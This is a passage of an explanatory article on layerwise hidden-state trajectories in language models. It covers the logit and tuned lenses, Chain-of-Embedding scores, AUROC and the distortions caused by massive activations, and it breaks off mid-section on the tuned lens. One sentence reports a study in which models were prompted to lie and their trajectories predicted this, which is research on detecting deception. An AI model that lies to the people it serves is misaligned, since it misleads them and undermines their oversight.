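# Layerwise representation trajectories as indicators of prediction stability in language models

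## What layerwise trajectories and prediction stability are

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every fragment that could come next. It computes those probabilities through a few dozen layers, each of which produces an intermediate result in the form of a vector, a long list of numbers. The layerwise trajectory is the path of these vectors from the first layer to the last. Several research groups now ask whether an answer is more likely to be wrong, or to come out differently on a second try, when the vectors wander or the prediction they imply changes in the late layers.

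### From text to a next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) lists the dimensions of six open models. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The larger gpt-oss-20B has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens but only 24 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers. Layer 20 is therefore close to the end of gpt-oss-20B but less than two-thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which is why many comparisons between models use relative depth.

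Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. Every layer then does two things. Its attention part mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward part transforms each position separately. Both parts output a vector, and the model adds that output to the vector it already had. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

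$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running vector that layers change only by adding to it, so any hidden state equals the starting vector plus all updates so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the stream is the only channel between the model's components, so whatever an early layer contributes to the final prediction has to pass through it.

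After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)\big)$$

The final normalisation, Norm, rescales the last hidden state to a standard size. All six models in Hu's table use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling the length of the last hidden state therefore has practically no effect on the prediction, which depends on the vector's direction. The output matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and produces one raw score, called a logit, per token. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. In an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5 for "Warsaw", 3 for "Poland" and 1 for "the", the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The generating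 program picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

Plain addition is standard but no longer universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models with several parallel residual streams, which learned matrices mix at every layer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the running sum with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with separate weights for each token. In such designs, the difference between consecutive states no longer equals one layer's contribution. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to several. A trajectory measure validated on Llama needs new tests before anyone relies on it for these models.

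### One prompt, layer by layer

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed a short prompt through GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. The prompt gave the capital of France as its one solved example, then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state, a technique called the logit lens, to see which token scored highest.

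When the model was asked for the capital of Poland, the rankings of "Poland" and "Warsaw" did not change for the first several layers. By layer 18 the top token was "Poland", and it was still "Poland" after the attention part of layer 19. Then the feed-forward part of layer 19 added its vector, and the top token became "Warsaw". It remained "Warsaw" through the remaining layers, which Merullo and colleagues call saturation. They found a similar sequence, with the subject first and the answer later, at roughly the same relative depth in models of up to 176 billion parameters. Their aggregate plots include only prompts that the models got right, so the plots cannot show whether the sequence differs for wrong answers.

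*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) examines the intermediate predictions of four open models on Wikipedia passages, using a version of the lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but about a third of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top predictions. A change of prediction between layers is therefore normal on ordinary text and does not by itself indicate a problem.

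### Two kinds of trajectory

The hidden states of a text can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A layerwise trajectory runs up a column, following one token through all the layers, while a token-wise trajectory runs along a row, following successive tokens within one layer. Researchers call both "trajectories", often without a qualifier. For example, *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) reports "straighter hidden-state trajectories" at sentence endings, a phrase that on its own could refer to either kind.

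In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measured movement between tokens and between layers on the same grid for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained to write out its working before it answers. Correct and incorrect solutions differed in their movement between tokens across a broad range of the higher layers, but in their movement between layers at only a few depths, so a result about one direction is not evidence about the other.

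A plot with layers along its axis can also mislead, because each point may describe movement between tokens. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) measured at every layer how sharply the path from token to token bends. The paths were straightest around layer 23 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL. More bending went with higher entropy, meaning a more spread-out next-token distribution, though the correlation peaked at only about 0.15. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) extends this token-wise work to the much larger Gemma-2-27B, again with one value per layer.

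*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) uses "trajectory" in another sense, for a sequence of hidden states taken from the same layer, one per turn of a conversation. Its "temporal curvature" is a cosine, which is close to 1 when the path is straight, whereas King and colleagues use an angle, which is large when the path bends. "High curvature" therefore has opposite meanings under the two definitions. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) does work across layers, but it sums only the feed-forward updates and leaves out those from attention.

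A layerwise trajectory can also describe a whole answer. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages the hidden states of all tokens in the response at each layer, giving one path per answer, whatever the answer's length. However, averaging gives a comma the same weight as the word that determines whether the answer is right, and the averaged path may not resemble any actual token's path.

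### Three meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" has a similar problem. It can describe a prediction that stays the same after a certain layer, as "Warsaw" did from layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium. A single run of the model is enough to observe this kind of stability. How early a prediction settles varies, and Hu finds that tokens settle in late layers in most of the six open models.

Answer stability is the rate, measured across many runs, at which a model's final answer stays the same when someone rewords the question, samples again, or slightly disturbs the hidden states. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a conversational variant, whether a model changes its answer on a later turn. King and colleagues disturb the model internally by adding a small vector to one hidden state, a fifth as long as the step to the next token, and then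 letting the computation continue. They record the change in entropy, but the same intervention could be used to count changed answers.

Some authors also use "unstable" loosely for answers that are wrong. Wang and colleagues introduce their method by saying that model outputs "can sometimes be unstable, leading to incorrect responses". Their experiments test correctness and do not measure whether the model would give the same answer to a reworded prompt.

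A prediction can settle well before the final layer and be stable, yet still be wrong. Suppose a 32-layer model is asked "What is the capital of Turkey?" and answers "Istanbul" instead of "Ankara". The token "Istanbul" ranks first from layer 20 to the end. The model gives the same answer to ten rewordings of the question, in twenty random samples, and after small disturbances at layer 15. A plausible cause would be training text in which Istanbul appears next to Turkey far more often than Ankara does, since that association would be present in every run.

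A correct answer can also be unstable. For example, a model may reach the right result of a hard calculation in only one of three samples. A prediction can also settle at layer 20 under each of two phrasings of a question, but on a different token for each phrasing. Across a large set of questions, correct answers may still tend to be the stable ones, but showing this statistical tendency requires separate evidence of correctness and stability.

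### Why anyone would want such a measure

The usual way to check an answer without knowing the truth is to generate several more and see whether they agree. This requires only the model's output, but five extra samples take about five times as much computation as the original answer. A trajectory score instead uses hidden states, which the model already computes while generating the first answer. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion parameters, but its hidden states amount to only 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000, numbers per token. Wang and colleagues report that their trajectory score adds only milliseconds. A service could compute such a score for every answer and send the doubtful ones to a slower check or a person. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of most commercial systems don't have.

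Trajectories are also of scientific interest because the change in representations during a run may reveal more than a snapshot of any single layer, as Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Representations in Motion*. They prompted models either to be honest or to lie about true and false statements, and report that trajectories alone strongly predicted the model's task and behaviour.

### Label-free and supervised scores

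A score is label-free if it requires no training on examples marked correct or incorrect. Furuya and Tanimura compare several families of label-free scores: the number of tokens generated, confidence measures based on the output probabilities, and trajectory measures, including that of Wang and colleagues. A supervised score comes from a classifier, usually called a probe, trained on marked examples. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* pairs hidden states from each layer of Gemma 3 4B with a label for whether the model then changed its answer. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) trains probes on several layers together and reports gains of 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer.

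Wang and colleagues object that probes often need correctness labels for training, which conflicts with their aim of doing without labels and limits how well the probes generalise to unseen data. The objection is fair, but their own "label-free" approach still relies on some labels, even though it avoids fitting a classifier. They settled the direction of their score after comparing the paths of correct and incorrect answers from one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Anyone who deploys the score also needs some labelled examples to find a sensible cut-off between "accept" and "check".

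### AUROC

Both Wang and colleagues and Furuya and Tanimura compare scores using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for incorrect answers.

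AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that the score sorts 83% of them correctly. In the example, a cut-off at 0.5 accepts one wrong answer and rejects one right one, so it sorts three of the five correctly. A cut-off at 0.3 sorts four correctly. AUROC does not indicate where to put the cut-off or whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of being right. It also depends on the labels. If they are "same answer after rewording" and "different answer" instead of "correct" and "incorrect", the same formula measures how well the score predicts answer stability. In the Turkish example, a high score for "Istanbul" would count as a success under the rewording labels and a failure under the correctness labels.

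## How to record hidden states and measure their movement

The AUROC of a trajectory score depends on which hidden states make up the trajectory, and this varies between published studies. Some follow a single token, others average over a prompt or an answer, and some rescale the vectors first. These choices can change a measured angle tenfold even when the model is the same, so two studies reporting "angular change" may have measured different things.

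### Choosing the token

The simplest trajectory follows a single token. The model uses the state at each position to predict the next token, so the trajectory that produced "Warsaw" in the Polish example belongs to the last token of the prompt. The states at "Warsaw" itself lead to a prediction of the token after it. It is easy to be off by one position, and the resulting numbers still look plausible.

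The last prompt token works well for one-word answers and less well for long ones. In several of the sample solutions that Wang and colleagues print, Llama-3-8B-Instruct opens with "Let's break", so the trajectory of the last prompt token describes the choice of a stock opening. Their method averages over the $T$ tokens of the response instead:

$$h_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_\ell^t$$

where $z_\ell^t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Another option is to use only the position that produces the final answer, but then someone has to find that position in every response.

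Researchers can also record hidden states for the prompt alone. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, average over the tokens of short prompts. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, follow each prompt token separately. A prompt trajectory is available before the model has written anything, so a service could use it to send hard questions elsewhere immediately. It may indicate that a question is difficult, but it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one because it is the same for every answer sampled from that prompt.

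Recording hidden states for long responses can use a lot of memory. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Speedup* that storing full hidden states takes too much memory, and they instead use the KV cache, the attention keys and values that serving software already stores. They average the cache over layers to get one vector per token, so their "KV-CoE" is a token-wise trajectory, although its name and measures come from the layerwise method. Anyone who needs only each layer's average hidden state can avoid most of the memory use by keeping a running total for each layer and discarding the individual states.

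### What averaging hides

Suppose an answer has two tokens. Between two layers, one token's state goes from (1,0) to (1,1) and the other's from (1,0) to (1,−1). Each state moves a distance of 1 and turns by 45 degrees. The average state is (1,0) at both layers, so the averaged trajectory shows no movement.

The average hidden state can never move further than the mean distance its tokens move, and it usually moves less. If $T$ tokens all take steps of the same size at right angles to one another, their average moves only $1/\sqrt{T}$ as far, which is a tenth of the distance for a 100-token answer. Real tokens also share some movement, which the average preserves, but a longer answer can still appear to move less because more of its tokens' movement cancels out.

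Averaging hidden states across tokens can also produce a change in direction that occurs in none of them. Suppose one token's state stays at (1,0) while another's grows from (0,1) to (0,3). Neither changes direction, but their average moves from (0.5,0.5) to (0.5,1.5), which turns it about 27 degrees towards the longer vector.

Measuring each token's movement first and then averaging the results avoids both problems. The result is a different quantity, the movement of a typical token. The two orders can give quite different values, so researchers need to state which one they used.

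### Normalisation and the embedding layer

In most current models, each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream before using it but leaves the stream itself unnormalised. Raw hidden states are therefore the natural record of what each layer added. Some researchers rescale every state to length 1, which leaves only its direction. The distance between two such states is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Step size and angle then contain the same information, so using both in a score adds none.

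Mixing raw and normalised states in one trajectory also distorts its measured movement. Aubry and colleagues define the last state of their trajectories as the output of the final normalisation, while the earlier states are raw. The same mixture can arise unnoticed because Transformers, the software library that Pandey and colleagues use, returns the last hidden state of GPT-2 and Llama models after the final normalisation. For example, a raw state of (30,40) has length 50. Dividing it by the root mean square of its entries gives about (0.85,1.13), with length 1.41. The trajectory appears to take a step of 48.6 even though the direction has not changed. This step adds to the path length, and the rescaling also changes the start-to-end distance.

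A researcher has to decide whether to start the path at the embedding or at layer 1. Wang and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues start at the embedding, and Pandey and colleagues do so to capture the whole change from raw token to contextual representation. The embedding contains nothing from the rest of the sentence, so the first step partly reflects the addition of context. Moving the start from the embedding to layer 1 changes the value for every answer in any measure that divides by the distance from start to end.

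### Steps that grow with depth

Later layers tend to take larger steps. Aubry and colleagues examined 38 open models on 1,200 prompts from six benchmarks. For each token they calculated the rate of growth that would turn the first step into the step at layer $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert}{\lVert x_1-x_0\rVert}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's state after layer $t$, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. If steps grow exponentially, $\alpha_t$ is the same at every depth. In most of the trained models, $\alpha_t$ was nearly constant. In untrained models with random weights, the steps were almost equal in size, so the growth comes from training.

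Even modest growth in step length gives the later layers more weight in a trajectory measure. If each step were 5% longer than the one before, the last of 32 steps would be about 4.5 times as long as the first, and the last eight would make up 41% of the path length. The total distance would then be a poor measure of movement in the early layers. Dividing each step by the length of the state it starts from gives a relative step. This suits the architecture better because the layers normalise their input, so an update of a given size matters less when the state is already long.

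### A few very large numbers

A few entries in the hidden state can also be far larger than the thousands of others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest entry in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. In Mixtral-8x7B the figures were 7,100 and 0.3. The paper calls an entry a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In its LLaMA2-7B example, at most four of roughly 40,000 entries met this definition.

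These entries always sit in the same few dimensions, and only a few tokens have them. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token of the text. LLaMA2-7B also has them on the first full stop or line break, and Mistral-7B on various punctuation marks and on words such as "and" or "of". In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Phi-2 and OPT they build up gradually over many layers. They can therefore produce a single very large step in one model and many moderate steps in another.

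Massive entries in a hidden state can hide large changes in the other entries when movement is measured by angle. On the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the two massive entries average 2,557 and −1,507 across texts, which gives them a combined length of 2,968. Suppose the other 4,094 entries have a typical size of 0.3, for a combined length of about 19. If the massive entries stay fixed between two middle layers while the others change so much that their old and new values are at right angles, the whole state turns by roughly half a degree, compared with 90 degrees if the massive entries were left out.

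Averaging over tokens lets the first token distort the measurement for the whole text. If the average covers ten tokens including the first, the same complete change in the remaining entries produces an angle of about 5 degrees, and over 100 tokens about 45 (assuming the remainder keeps its length of 19). The measured angle would then rise with the length of the text even though the underlying change stayed the same. A final normalisation adds another distortion. It brings all tokens to a similar length just before the last average, so the first token loses most of its influence in a single step and the averaged trajectory turns sharply.

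Excluding the first token doesn't always remove the massive activations. Many models expect a special marker at the beginning of a text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B, the massive activations occur on the first full stop when the marker is missing and on the marker when it is present. If the marker is inserted after the full stop, they occur on both. In Llama-2, they depend on the starting position rather than the marker. The description of any trajectory experiment should therefore include whether the software added a marker. Averaging over the response alone excludes the first token of the text, but may still include affected punctuation in a model like Mistral-7B.

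A researcher can leave these entries out of the distance calculation without changing the model. Sun and colleagues tested what the entries do by changing four of them in LLaMA2-7B during a run. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their usual averages left it at 68.94%. The model needs the entries, but their exact values on a particular text hardly matter, so they are poor evidence about that text.

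*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five dimensions drove most of the variation in similarity between hidden states. Removing a single dimension from the comparison often completely changed which tokens counted as similar. The paper recommends standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's average over a reference set of texts and dividing by its standard deviation. If each layer has its own averages, the difference between standardised states at consecutive layers measures how the text has moved relative to the reference texts, not the layer's update. Using the same averages and standard deviations for all layers makes the difference a rescaled version of the update.

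### Step, angle, turn and detour

With the states chosen, the basic measures are short formulas. The magnitude change is the length of one step:

$$M_\ell = \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert$$

The angular change is the angle between two adjacent states, seen from the origin:

$$A_\ell = \arccos\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

The update curvature compares two successive steps instead of two states. With $v_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$,

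$$\kappa_\ell = \arccos\frac{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert\,\lVert v_{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

The two angles are easy to confuse, but one can be zero when the other is large. A state that moves from (1,0) to (1,1) to (1,2) travels in a straight line, so its update curvature is 0 degrees, but its angular changes are 45 and about 18 degrees. A state that moves from (1,0) to (2,0) and back has no angular change, but its update curvature is 180 degrees.

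The detour ratio divides the length of the whole path by the straight-line distance between its ends:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} M_\ell}{\lVert h_L - h_0\rVert}$$

The ratio is 1 for a straight path without reversals and higher for a path that wanders. It becomes very large when the last state is close to the first, even if the path is short.

Aubry and colleagues use a relative of this ratio called the line-shape score, which rescales every step to length 1 before dividing so that large late steps don't dominate. The average was 4.25 for trained models and 6.54 for the same architectures with random weights. They describe this as the emergence of linearity. The trained paths are straighter than a path of $L$ steps at right angles to one another, which scores $\sqrt{L}$, or 5.7 for 32 layers, but they are still far from a straight line, which scores 1.

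### The Chain-of-Embedding scores

Wang and colleagues combine step size and angle into one number per answer. In their comparison of correct and incorrect answers, correct ones had larger relative steps and smaller relative angles. Their score CoE-R (R for real numbers) therefore adds the steps and subtracts the angles, after dividing each by the corresponding change from start to end:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A_\ell}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

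The steps add up to the path length, so the first part of the sum is simply the detour ratio $D$. The second part is an angular detour ratio, which we can write as $D_A$: the total of all the angles divided by the angle between the first and last states. The formula becomes

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{D - D_A}{L}$$

A high CoE-R thus means that the path is indirect in distance but direct in angle. One weakness of this form is that $D_A$ becomes very large when the last state points almost the same way as the embedding, because $A(h_0,h_L)$ is then small. For example, angles totalling 90 degrees along the path give $D_A = 1$ when the embedding and last state are 90 degrees apart, but $D_A = 18$ when they are 5 degrees apart.

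The designers of the score were aware that one abnormal value could swamp the rest, and proposed CoE-C (C for complex numbers) as a sturdier alternative. It turns each layer's step into an arrow on a flat sheet, with length $M_\ell$ and direction $A_\ell$. The arrows are then added end to end, and the score is the length of the result divided by the number of layers:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_\ell M_\ell\cos A_\ell\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_\ell M_\ell\sin A_\ell\Big)^2}$$

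Here the steps are raw distances, but the algorithm in the paper's appendix first divides every $M_\ell$ by the start-to-end distance. These two versions of CoE-C can rank the same answers differently. If all angles are equal, the raw version ranks answers by their average step and the divided version by their detour ratio. An answer with long vectors and a straight path can therefore score higher than one with short vectors and a winding path in the raw version, but lower in the divided version.

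Wang and colleagues' argument that CoE-C is more robust than CoE-R fits the appendix version of the scores better. If one step grows by $\Delta$, the combined vector grows by at most $\Delta$, so the raw CoE-C rises by at most $\Delta/L$. They compare this with a rise of exactly $\Delta/L$ in CoE-R, but their definition of CoE-R also divides the step by the start-to-end distance. The comparison holds when both scores are divided by this distance, as in the appendix. The argument also covers only abnormal steps, not the small start-to-end angle that can make CoE-R become very large.

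The CoE-C score also stays the same when every angle increases by the same amount, because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the length of their sum. An answer whose state turns by 10 degrees at every layer gets the same score as one whose state turns by 80 degrees at every layer, if the lengths of their steps match. The score falls when the angles differ from one another. Wang and colleagues argue that larger angles nearly always lower the score, because an unusual angle tends to differ from the others in its path. That is plausible for a single unusual layer, but the argument fails if an incorrect answer has larger angles throughout.

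### A worked example

A path through the states (1,0), (1,1) and (0,2) has two steps, with lengths 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.414. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees as seen from the origin. The straight-line distance from (1,0) to (0,2) is $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.236, and the angle between these two states is 90 degrees. The detour ratio is 2.414/2.236 = 1.080. The angular detour ratio is 90/90 = 1, so CoE-R is (1.080 − 1)/2 = 0.040.

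Both arrows in CoE-C point in the same direction, so their lengths add. The raw score is 2.414/2 = 1.207. With the same step lengths but angles of 0 and 90 degrees, the score would drop to 0.866. The appendix version divides 1.207 by 2.236 and gives 0.540.

Now multiply every state by 10. Nothing about the shape of the path has changed.

| Measure | Original path | Every state × 10 |
|---|---|---|
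| Path length | 2.414 | 24.14 |
| Start-to-end distance | 2.236 | 22.36 |
| Detour ratio | 1.080 | 1.080 |
| Angular changes | 45°, 45° | 45°, 45° |
| Update curvature | 45° | 45° |
| CoE-R | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| CoE-C, main equation | 1.207 | 12.07 |
| CoE-C, appendix algorithm | 0.540 | 0.540 |

The raw CoE-C grows with the length of the hidden-state vectors, so its values are not comparable between models with different typical vector lengths. Within one model, it also depends on answer length, because averaging over a long answer shrinks the steps between layers. Dividing by the start-to-end distance offsets at least part of this effect, because that distance shrinks too.

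The example also shows how the starting point affects CoE-R. If the embedding is included as an extra state (1,−1) at the start of the path, the detour ratio happens to stay at 1.080 and the angular ratio stays at 1, but CoE-R falls from 0.040 to 0.027 because there are now three steps instead of two.

Later papers have altered the formulas further. Xing and colleagues define CoE-R as a weighted sum of steps and angles, without dividing by the start-to-end change. In their CoE-C, the angle is the vertical coordinate of a point instead of the direction of an arrow. The example then gives 1.44, with angles in radians and an average over the two steps. More importantly, a larger angle now always raises the score, so a CoE-C result from one paper doesn't necessarily replicate a result from the other.

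### The usual shape across depth

Pandey and colleagues set out to describe what layerwise trajectories normally look like. They used three small models: GPT-2 Small with 12 layers, TinyLlama-1.1B with 22 and Qwen2.5-1.5B with 28. They wrote 150 prompts, 30 for each of five types:

- words from three categories, such as animals or vehicles
- variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a small cat"
- analogies
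- short chains of reasoning
- ambiguous words such as "bank" in two different sentences

They computed five measures. The first two are path length and update curvature. The third is the cosine similarity between adjacent layers, which is the cosine of the angular change, so a low value means a large turn. The fourth is a convergence index, the average distance to prompts outside a category minus the average distance within it, which is positive when related prompts cluster together. The fifth, which they call representational stability, is the cosine between the states of two wordings at the same layer and does not measure whether the answer is stable.

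The cosine similarities suggested three phases. In the first quarter of GPT-2's layers, similarity between neighbours was 0.35 to 0.55, or turns of roughly 57 to 70 degrees. Through the middle half it rose to 0.70–0.85, or 32 to 46 degrees. In the last quarter it dipped to 0.60–0.70, as the states presumably adjusted to the output vocabulary. The authors report the same sequence in the other two models.

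Trajectories also differed between prompts. The representations of related words moved closer together in the middle and late layers, and the convergence index peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. Average update curvature was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for variations in wording, with analogies in between. The representations of an ambiguous word's two meanings began to separate just over a fifth of the way through the layers and ended about five times as far apart as they started, while the distance between unambiguous pairs barely changed.

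The four controls for these results differ in how much they rule out. In one, assigning the category labels at random reduced the peak convergence index to 0.02–0.03, so the clustering depends on the categories. In another, using untrained models with random weights shrank the curvature differences between prompt types to less than 0.05 radians and raised the cosine similarity above 0.92 at every layer, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from training.

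Shuffling the order of the layers removed the steady rise in convergence. This was almost certain to happen, because the index is calculated separately for each layer and shuffling only rearranges its values. The fourth control repeated the plots with three methods of projecting the states into two dimensions. It protects against misleading plots but has no bearing on the numerical results, which come from the full vectors.

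None of the controls equalises prompt length. A typical reasoning prompt is "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins", while a typical variation in wording is "a cat". The higher curvature of the reasoning prompts may therefore come partly from their length or punctuation. Length can't be the whole explanation, because single words such as "eagle" also had higher curvature than the variations in wording, at 0.51 against 0.31 radians in GPT-2.

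Pandey and colleagues chose averaging because they consider it robust to positional artefacts, but the first token may still distort the average. Sun and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-2, have massive activations only on the first token. That token makes up a large share of the average in a short prompt, and the whole trajectory in a one-token prompt. A large constant component should push the similarity between middle layers towards 1, so values of 0.70 to 0.85 are lower than expected.

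The curvatures are also surprisingly small. A turn of 0.31 radians is about 18 degrees. Even if all eleven turns in GPT-2 were that large and bent the same way, the line-shape score would be about 1.9. This is far below the average of 4.25 that Aubry and colleagues measured for single tokens in other, mostly deeper models. Averaging across tokens may explain some of the gap, because it cancels sideways movement that differs between them.

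Some details of the paper are also inconsistent. It gives the prompt length as 5 to 15 tokens but lists "cat" among the prompts. It reports a 5.6-fold separation for ambiguous words in GPT-2, but its distances of 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end imply a factor of about 6.1. The caption of the corresponding plot refers to "mock data". The three phases are a reasonable hypothesis about small models, but the exact values need an independent check. The code is public and, according to the paper, extracting all hidden states takes under four hours on one consumer graphics card, so a rerun without the first token and with prompts of equal length would need little compute.

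## How to find the layer at which a prediction settles

Distances and angles describe how a hidden state changes, but not which token the model would predict at each layer. Finding the layer at which a prediction settles requires a lens, which turns an intermediate hidden state into a next-token distribution, and a rule for deciding when that distribution has stopped changing. Changing either the lens or the rule can shift the result by many layers for the same token in the same run.

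### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method takes the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the last one:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer, $p_L$ is the model's actual output. The last hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus the updates from all later layers, so $p_\ell$ is the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

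The post compares each $p_\ell$ with the final distribution by its top token, by the rank it gives to the model's final top token, and by a divergence between the two distributions. The final top token is often among the leading candidates in the middle layers before it reaches first place, so its rank shows progress that can't be seen from the top token alone. The top token can also change from one wrong guess to another. After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at first and later a comma, while the text continued with "billion".

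A late change doesn't always mean that the text is difficult for a person. One of the post's prompts contains "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma". A reader could predict it by copying the earlier phrase, but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers.

The logit lens works only if intermediate states use roughly the same coordinates as the final state. A model could rotate its hidden state at every layer, undo the rotations at the end, and produce the same output, but its lens readings would be nonsense. A nonsensical reading therefore doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks the answer. The post suggests that transformers mostly keep the same coordinates across layers, because each layer adds to the existing vector and nothing changes the coordinates unless training favors changing them.

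### Where the logit lens goes wrong

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method fails on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when modified to keep the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the one the model had just read.

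In a model where the lens shows the input token in the early layers, an unchanging top token in those layers is not a settled prediction. If the next token happens to repeat the input, as in "very very", the lens can show the right token from the first layer, before the model has predicted the repetition, so the prediction looks settled when it isn't.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) link a similar pattern in Mamba, a language model without attention, to its use of one matrix both to embed input tokens and score output tokens. Sharing the matrix can't be enough on its own to explain the pattern, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and nostalgebraist found that its early layers almost never look like the input.

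The logit lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample, once for an intermediate layer and once for the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. The same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits, despite their difference in size. The bias in GPT-Neo persists until the very end of the network, so it can make predictions appear to settle late for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

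Belrose and colleagues give two likely causes. First, the lens replaces all later updates with zero, but their average may be far from zero. If it is, the output matrix receives a kind of vector it never gets in a normal run. Second, the directions in which hidden states vary most drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, for example, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation from then on.

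### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. According to the documentation of the accompanying software, *Tuned Lens*, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer.

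Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so that the intermediate distribution comes as close as possible to the final one on average:

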